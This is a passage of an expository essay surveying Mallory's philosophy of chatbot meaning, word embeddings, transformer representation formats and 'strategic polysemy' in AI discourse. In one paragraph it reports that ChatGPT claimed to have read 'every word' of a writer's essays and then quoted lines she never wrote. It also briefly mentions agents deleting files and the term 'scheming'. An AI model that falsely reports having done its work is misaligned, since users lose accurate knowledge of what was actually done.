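The result counts as knowledge because the calculator's outputs reliably match those of arithmetic, whereas a Ouija board's messages don't reliably match anything relevant. How far to trust a chatbot likewise depends on its design and training data, and Mallory doesn't offer a general rule. The user reads the output through pretence, but has reason to believe it because it is reliable. Most of the explanation of how people gain knowledge from chatbots therefore falls outside fictionalism, which Mallory counts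 as an advantage.

Reading a calculator's display requires knowing what the numerals stand for, but it isn't obvious that it requires imagining anybody using them. A driver can read a fuel gauge without pretending that the car is speaking. Mallory needs a further reason to think that interpreting a calculator involves an imagined speaker, and Sosa's way of talking may be only a figure of speech.

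Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that Mallory puts chatbots on the same level as calculators, even though chatbots can defend, explain and take back what they have said. They suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", much like a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" Mallory had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that video-game characters have become far more convincing since Pac-Man but are just as fictional.

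Williams and Bayne also have evidence about what happens inside the models. In experiments on two models from the LLaMA family, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true. Better animation, by contrast, doesn't give Pac-Man anything like a belief. Mallory could reply that a belief-like state still isn't an intention to communicate, but an intentionalist can no longer assume that a chatbot has nothing relevant inside it.

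### Are there words on the screen?

If chatbot text is only a prop, it may not even contain words. In the paper's fourth footnote, Mallory discusses an example from Herman Cappelen in which someone finds what looks like a written request for a quarter on the ground and uses it to ask people for money. The writing turns out to be an accidental ink spill. Cappelen thinks it would be preposterous to deny that the person asked for a quarter, or that the marks were English.

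Mallory replies that it depends on what one means by "word". If a word is just a shape, there are words on the screen, and there could be words in a cloud, but there are none if a word is a unit of communication that somebody produced intentionally. This leads back to Mallory's earlier theory of words as actions, on which a chatbot produces real words only if it has the relevant capacities itself. One would then have to examine what the chatbot can do as well as what its text looks like.

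Cappelen's example may help with a puzzle Connolly raises in *Conversations with Chatbots*. A novelist writes some chapters and has a language model write the others. If the model's text is meaningless, readers move between meaningful and meaningless text without noticing. Mallory could say that the novelist gives the model's chapters a meaning by publishing them as part of the book, just as someone can use an ink spill to ask for money. But much chatbot text reaches its reader without anyone first adopting it as their own. Connolly thinks fictionalism is a promising approach to such conversations, since the user supplies the meaning.

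### Critics who think the output is meaningful

Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view. In a 2021 book they extended theories of meaning to cover machines, and on Mallory's reading they recommend interpreting bots in whatever way gives people the most knowledge. Mallory objects that this confuses what a bot's output means with whether people can learn from it. People can also learn from a footprint, even though it doesn't contain a sentence.

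Cappelen and Dever have since gone further and argued that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires. They think people explain its behaviour in these terms so successfully that philosophers should hesitate to overrule them. Mallory could reply that readers also explain Sherlock Holmes's actions very successfully by citing his beliefs. Stone and Stojnić (2026) complain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT.

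Stone and Stojnić offer a more modest defence of meaning, which is a greater threat to Mallory's position. They doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they deny that words need such intentions to be meaningful, even when people use them. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The sentence is then false, not meaningless, although the speaker never intended to use that word. On their account, the speaker has still used the word "rats" because the speaker's brain selected it from its stored vocabulary, and the word goes back through a chain of speakers to whoever coined it.

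Stone and Stojnić conclude that language models produce real English words, with their ordinary meanings, because the models select items they acquired from human text. A wave that leaves the same marks in the sand doesn't produce words, because it makes no such selection. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, which makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

They add that critics of chatbots need the output to mean something. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. One can't call what it said false unless it has a meaning. Mallory has a fairly good answer. Within the game, ChatGPT made a claim about real essays, and anyone can read them and see that the claim doesn't fit.

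Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić, because many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines whom "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules determine this. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make much better sense. The example is striking, but philosophers who favor intentions will probably want to see whether such rules can settle every case.

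Mallory could answer the main argument by pointing out that slips of the tongue happen to people who usually say what they intend, so these slips don't show that a system with no intentions could mean anything. The chess program is harder to explain away. When it checkmates you, you have really lost, and nobody has to pretend that you have. Mallory would need to say why acting in accordance with the rules is enough in chess but not in English.

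If Stone and Stojnić are right, the problem of bot speech as Mallory states it would disappear, but part of fictionalism could survive. They leave open whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, itself means anything when it produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Users tend to treat the sentence as somebody's answer, and make-believe could explain why they imagine a speaker, while convention explains what the words mean.

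### Attached and deluded users

Mallory says that people's dealings with chatbots are often "epistemically innocent". They may still be harmful. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, consider systems that detect and imitate emotion, and conclude that fictionalism is illuminating but doesn't resolve ethical worries such as emotional dependency, exploitation and loss of autonomy. This seems right, since people can become addicted to slot machines while knowing what they are. Mallory's argument is about what users believe, and a user with no false beliefs can still be lonely or exploited.

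Other fictionalists have paid more attention to feelings. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue that an artificial agent can prolong or intensify a person's emotions, and that people imagine what it does when they aren't looking. Louise Vennells, reporting on a later paper by Roberts, writes that people are more likely to accept false or harmful information when it seems to come from a trusted, friendly companion. If so, the game of make-believe that lets people learn from a chatbot can also make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

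Some speech acts may not fit the theory. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) questions whether users can treat an apology as make-believe, as they do a statement. Users can still learn the right time for a film from a pretend statement, but it's unclear what use a pretend apology is.

Mallory accepts that some chatbot users are deluded. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and people who argue with bots on Twitter often think they are arguing with a person. Mallory claims only that users need not be deluded and normally aren't. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the public has become much more inclined to attribute minds to AI. This doesn't refute Mallory, since such attributions could be part of a game, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many users are pretending.

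Deluded users also raise a problem about knowledge. Someone who believes that a booking system is a person can get the right train time from it, just like someone who is pretending. Mallory compares this user to a viewer who wrongly believes that the film *Fargo* tells a true story and learns from it that Fargo is in North Dakota. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs formed this way count as knowledge, and Mallory leaves the question open. If they do, people can learn from meaningless text without make-believe, so make-believe explains less about knowledge than the calculator example suggests.

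### Intentions and the agents of 2026

Mallory limits the theory to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and allows that later systems might have intentions. Since then, developers have built agents that can carry out much longer tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. Many philosophers think of an intention as a commitment that rules out some later choices. A system that keeps to a plan throughout such a task seems to have something similar, so it is harder than in 2023 to say that bots have no intentions.

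Grice required a more specific intention, to affect someone's beliefs by having them recognise that intention. Writing a program doesn't call for this, though asking a user to clarify an ambiguous instruction might. Stone and Stojnić think that step-by-step reasoning and other agentic additions don't help, because the system still selects whatever text scores best on a measure it acquired in training. This seems too quick, since we can also describe people's choices in terms of neurons without concluding that they have no intentions. If some agents have communicative intentions, the intentionalist argument doesn't apply to them, and the same sentence could be literally meaningful from an agent but only fictionally meaningful from an older chatbot.

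## Work at Durham on neural networks and the language of AI

In the 2023 paper on chatbots, Mallory held that something inside a chatbot could represent things even if the chatbot's sentences are meaningless. Neuroscientists say that activity in the brain's first visual area represents edges, and whether they are right doesn't depend on any theory of what the English word "edge" means. Mallory took up the separate question of what neural networks represent in two papers published in 2026.

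### What a word embedding represents

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, published in *Mind & Language*, Mallory analyses one algorithm for producing word embeddings. He had given a talk with the same title at Umeå University in Sweden while still at Oslo. The algorithm in the talk was Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. It is a good place to start because it is much simpler than a modern chatbot.

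In one version of Word2Vec, the program goes through a large body of text and tries to predict each word's neighbours. Every word starts with a random list of numbers. When a prediction is poor, the program adjusts the numbers slightly so that it would have done better. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they contain two, and the program only has to predict whether a word's neighbour is "drank" or "drove". After training, it might have these embeddings:

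| Word | Embedding | Chance of "drank" | Chance of "drove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (0.9, 0.1) | 92% | 8% |
| coffee | (0.8, 0.2) | 86% | 14% |
| lorry | (0.1, 0.9) | 8% | 92% |

The possible neighbours have lists too, say (3, 0) for "drank" and (0, 3) for "drove". To score "tea" with "drank", the program calculates the dot product of their lists by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The score with "drove" is 0.3. To turn the scores into chances, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 14.9 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum. "Tea" and "coffee" end up with similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, even though neither is labelled as a drink.

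Teleosemantics is the view that what a state represents depends on its function. Proponents usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection or a similar process selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping explains why hearts were selected. Mallory uses a version that focuses on the consumer, the mechanism that uses a representation. Other bees can use a honeybee's dance to find nectar only if the nectar is where the dance indicates, so the dance represents the nectar's location. It also directs the bees there. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the term "pushmi-pullyu" for a representation that both describes and directs, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

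Mallory argues that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations too, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. In the example, training plays the role of natural selection. It kept the numbers for "tea" because they led to good predictions, which they do only if "tea" occurs near "drank" much more often than near "drove". The embedding describes that fact and directs the rest of the program to predict accordingly, so it is about the word "tea" rather than the drink.

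Mallory also argues that embeddings are iconic in Millikan's sense: changes to the representation correspond to changes in what it represents. When a bee dances at a different angle, it indicates a different direction. Similarly, adding (−0.8, 0.8) to the embedding of "tea" gives the embedding of "lorry". Adding half as much gives (0.5, 0.5), which would suit a word that is equally common near "drank" and "drove".

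The main difficulty is an old one for teleosemantics. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and natural selection favored this because such things were usually flies. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things. "Tea" likewise occurs near "drank" because people drink tea, so one could say that its embedding represents a fact about tea. Mallory has a good answer for Word2Vec. The program only has to predict words, and it would do just as well if nobody drank tea, provided the texts were the same.

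But engineers seldom want Word2Vec for its predictions. They usually discard the part that predicts and give the embeddings to another program, such as one that sorts customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The embeddings may represent something else if that program is the consumer, or if an artefact's function depends on what its designers wanted it for, an issue Mallory planned to discuss in the Umeå talk. Mallory could accept that the same numbers have different contents in different programs, but then there would be no general answer to what a word embedding represents.

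### Formats inside a language model

A map represents a city partly by sharing its structure, and perhaps a language model represents things in the same way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines whether shared structure could let models that have only dealt with text represent the world beyond it. Mallory's "Formats of representation in large language models", in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, concerns the different ways a model might represent things, regardless of what those things are.

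*Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, by Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, distinguishes a representation's content, what it is about, from its vehicle, the physical state that carries it. A photograph and a written description can both be about a red door but differ in format. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs*, a summary of the paper for the Brains blog, assumes that neural networks represent something and argues that they use several kinds of vehicle and format. Human languages are similarly mixed, since they have words for objects, sentences that can be true or false, and ways of marking a question or a command.

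Mallory distinguishes three formats of representation. In a nominal format, relations between the vehicles mean nothing. For example, a model replaces each piece of text with a code number before processing it. If "tea" is 512 and "lorry" is 513, the closeness of the numbers doesn't make the words alike. In an analogue format, the vehicles have a structure that mirrors something in the world, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer mirrors the temperature. A structural format also requires that something uses the relations between the vehicles. A walker who plans a route by measuring the distance between two villages on a map uses the map as a structural representation.

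Mallory's evidence comes mainly from the architecture of the networks, and especially from the operations it makes possible. Modern language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. Take the sentence "The cup fell off the table because it was wobbly." For each word, an attention head computes two new lists of numbers, a query and a key. Suppose the query for "it" is (1, 2), the key for "cup" is (2, 0) and the key for "table" is (1, 2). The dot products are 2 for "cup" and 5 for "table". If these were the only two candidates, the same calculation as before would give "table" 95% of the weight, and the head would update "it" mostly with information from "table". (Real attention heads also scale the scores and compare many more words.)

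The head has computed a relation between two vehicles and used the result, as a structural format requires. An older recurrent network compresses everything it has processed so far into a single list and has no operation for comparing one word's embedding with another's. Mallory suggests that attention heads are so powerful because they let the network use information that was previously only implicit in the relations between vehicles. The argument shows that a transformer can use structural representation, but finding out what a particular head's scores correspond to, if anything, requires experiments on trained models.

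In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley objects that the second and third formats are the same. A thermometer is analogue in one dimension and a photograph in several, and Maley holds that structural representation is just analogue representation in several dimensions. Mallory replies that the number of dimensions is irrelevant. If the liquid in a thermometer also darkened as it warmed, this would add a second dimension but make no difference to anyone who read only the height. Mallory seems right that there is a real difference between the formats, though Maley could say that it is a difference in how people use analogue representations and doesn't require a new kind of representation.

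Maley did persuade Mallory that his definitions of the two formats were too strict. In the paper, Mallory defined both in terms of partial isomorphism, under which no two vehicles can have the same content. He now calls this requirement "a very strange condition". Maley prefers homomorphism, which allows two vehicles to share a content, as "sofa" and "couch" do. In Mallory's formulation, a function f from vehicles to contents is a homomorphism if a relation R holds between two vehicles x₁ and x₂ exactly when a corresponding relation R′ holds between f(x₁) and f(x₂).

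Klein (2025) raises a different challenge in *What do Language Models Model?*, arguing that human language depends on "supralinear" formats, roughly ones with more structure than items in a row, and that transformers support a linear format at best. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Klein allows that language models can represent complex structures but thinks their own formats are remarkably simple. This is compatible with much of what Mallory says, since a model could have several simple formats. Klein also concludes that language models are models of the text they were trained on, which fits Mallory's account of word embeddings. Mallory's forthcoming chapter in *Communicating with AI* has a title in the same spirit, "Large Language Models are Stochastic Measuring Devices".

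Mallory's assumption that networks represent anything at all is also open to question. In the same special issue, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that neuroscientists are too quick to find representations in the brain, because a state's causal role can often explain the same behavior without reference to what the state is about. They think the evidence should include how later computations use the state. Mallory insists that there be operations that use a relation, which is a step towards meeting that standard.

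### Strategic polysemy

Even the word "representation" may mislead. In the special issue, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster also argue that AI researchers use it to mean something fundamentally different from what cognitive scientists mean. Mallory discusses a similar problem with other AI terms in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. He wrote it with Travis LaCroix, also a philosopher at Durham, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that the field benefits from words with a modest technical sense and a much grander everyday one.

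A word is polysemous if it has two or more related senses, which is usually innocent. By one of the paper's definitions, polysemy is strategic when a speaker means to convey two senses, either to different audiences or to one audience while still being able to deny one of them. Puns are a harmless example. LaCroix and colleagues are interested in a harmful kind, "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Suppose a company announces that its new model can reason. Customers imagine it thinking a problem through, but when a critic objects, the company says that "reasoning" only means producing intermediate text before the answer.

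LaCroix and colleagues don't think glosslighting has to be deliberate. It can also result from predictable misunderstandings and from institutions that reward exciting language. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone in the field is lying, and it fits the paper's introduction, which counts exploiting a word's flexibility as strategic even when the exploitation is merely foreseeable. But it fits badly with the definition above, which requires an intention to convey both senses. Without that requirement, it is also harder to distinguish strategic use of a misleading word from a bad choice of word.

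They discuss several terms in detail:

- "Reasoning": Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, left it open whether a network that writes out intermediate steps is really reasoning. The title of their paper nevertheless says that the method "elicits reasoning".
- "Hallucination": People who hallucinate seem to perceive something that isn't there, but a language model that invents a citation has no perceptions. In 1982 a researcher already used the word for a program's serious misreadings of text, and thought the program would do better to produce nothing. Image researchers later used it for invented details that could be useful.
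- "Alignment": The word suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, while developers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well outputs match people's recorded preferences. Programmers once called unintended behavior a bug.
- "Agent": In philosophy, an agent can deliberate and may be morally responsible. An AI agent is a model in a loop that produces text, uses software tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

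According to LaCroix and colleagues, such words help companies sell products, researchers win funding, journalists write headlines and investors believe in future growth. The public and policymakers lose because the words make it harder for them to understand the systems they have to make decisions about. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign if people blame the "agent" for a failure instead of the company that deployed it. LaCroix and colleagues cite a marketing study in which Stephanie Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might benefit from aiming products at these people.

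They propose avoiding terms that non-experts will predictably misunderstand, and say that scare quotes and footnotes aren't enough. They offer a table of plainer descriptions for researchers who speak to journalists or officials, though they accept that specialists may still need the shorthand. In the table, an agent becomes a "model wrapped in a control loop", with memory, tools and a way of selecting tasks. The idea goes back to Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested they use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that the part understood something.

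Brigitte Nerlich, who co-wrote a 2001 article on polysemy that the three cite, welcomed the paper in *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (Making Science Public, 2026). The diagnosis is often convincing, but some of the replacements are no better than the originals. The table defines hallucination as output that diverges from the training distribution, but the main text describes an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence given that distribution. Both descriptions leave out the fact that the citation is false, which is what a reader most needs to know. "Bug" is also misleading if it suggests that somebody could find and correct a faulty line of code.

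The entry on introspection is more contentious. It states that a model has no access to its own internal states and only produces text that resembles descriptions of them. Researchers are still investigating whether this is true. Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can report facts about itself that a stronger model can't work out from the first model's training data. Patrick Butlin, another contributor to the special issue, finds some evidence, though not conclusive, that language models represent their own representations. Someone who used the table to brief a minister would present one side of a scientific dispute as a neutral translation.

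A literal description of a mechanism can also leave out what it achieves. The table accurately defines attention as "weighted similarity operations", but Mallory's paper on formats explains how those operations let a network use relations between the things it represents.

### Power, capital and Mallory's public views

Mallory's "Inquisitive injustice" (2026) is about the power to set a conversation's agenda, which people can use without openly disagreeing with anyone. Suppose managers call a meeting about how to introduce a new shift pattern, and a cleaner asks whether the company needs one. If the managers move on, they haven't disputed anything the cleaner said, but the question goes unanswered. Established vocabulary can have a similar effect. LaCroix and colleagues point out that one can say "language models hallucinate" without explanation, but anyone who wants to deny it has to explain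 at length what they mean.

"Abstraction and the Value Form" (2026), in *Inquiry*, takes its title from a term in Karl Marx's *Capital*. Marx used "value form" for the form a commodity's value takes when it is exchanged for another, as when twenty yards of linen are worth one coat. People who trade linen for coats treat weaving and tailoring as equivalent amounts of labour, whether or not they think about it. Of Mallory's publications, this is the closest in subject to the question on his Durham University profile of how new technologies will affect capital and labour, which is left unanswered there.

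Mallory's most direct public statement about AI and society is the paper on strategic polysemy, written with two co-authors. The three worry that powerful companies profit from exaggerated claims while people who are already vulnerable bear the risks, and that automation can make a discriminatory institution look objective. Apart from that paper, Mallory seems to have made no public statement on AI risk or regulation, including in talks or interviews.

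They also dismiss fears about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. In their view, misleading words encourage both utopian hopes and panic, which serve to generate hype "for the accumulation of capital". In their table, they describe superintelligence as speculative and non-existent, and reduce "scheming" to "goal-conditioned text". This is the least persuasive part of the paper. If an agent's text is a command that a computer carries out, the deleted files are gone whatever one calls the text. Some of the people who warn about superintelligence also want companies to stop trying to build it, which seems unlikely to attract investors.
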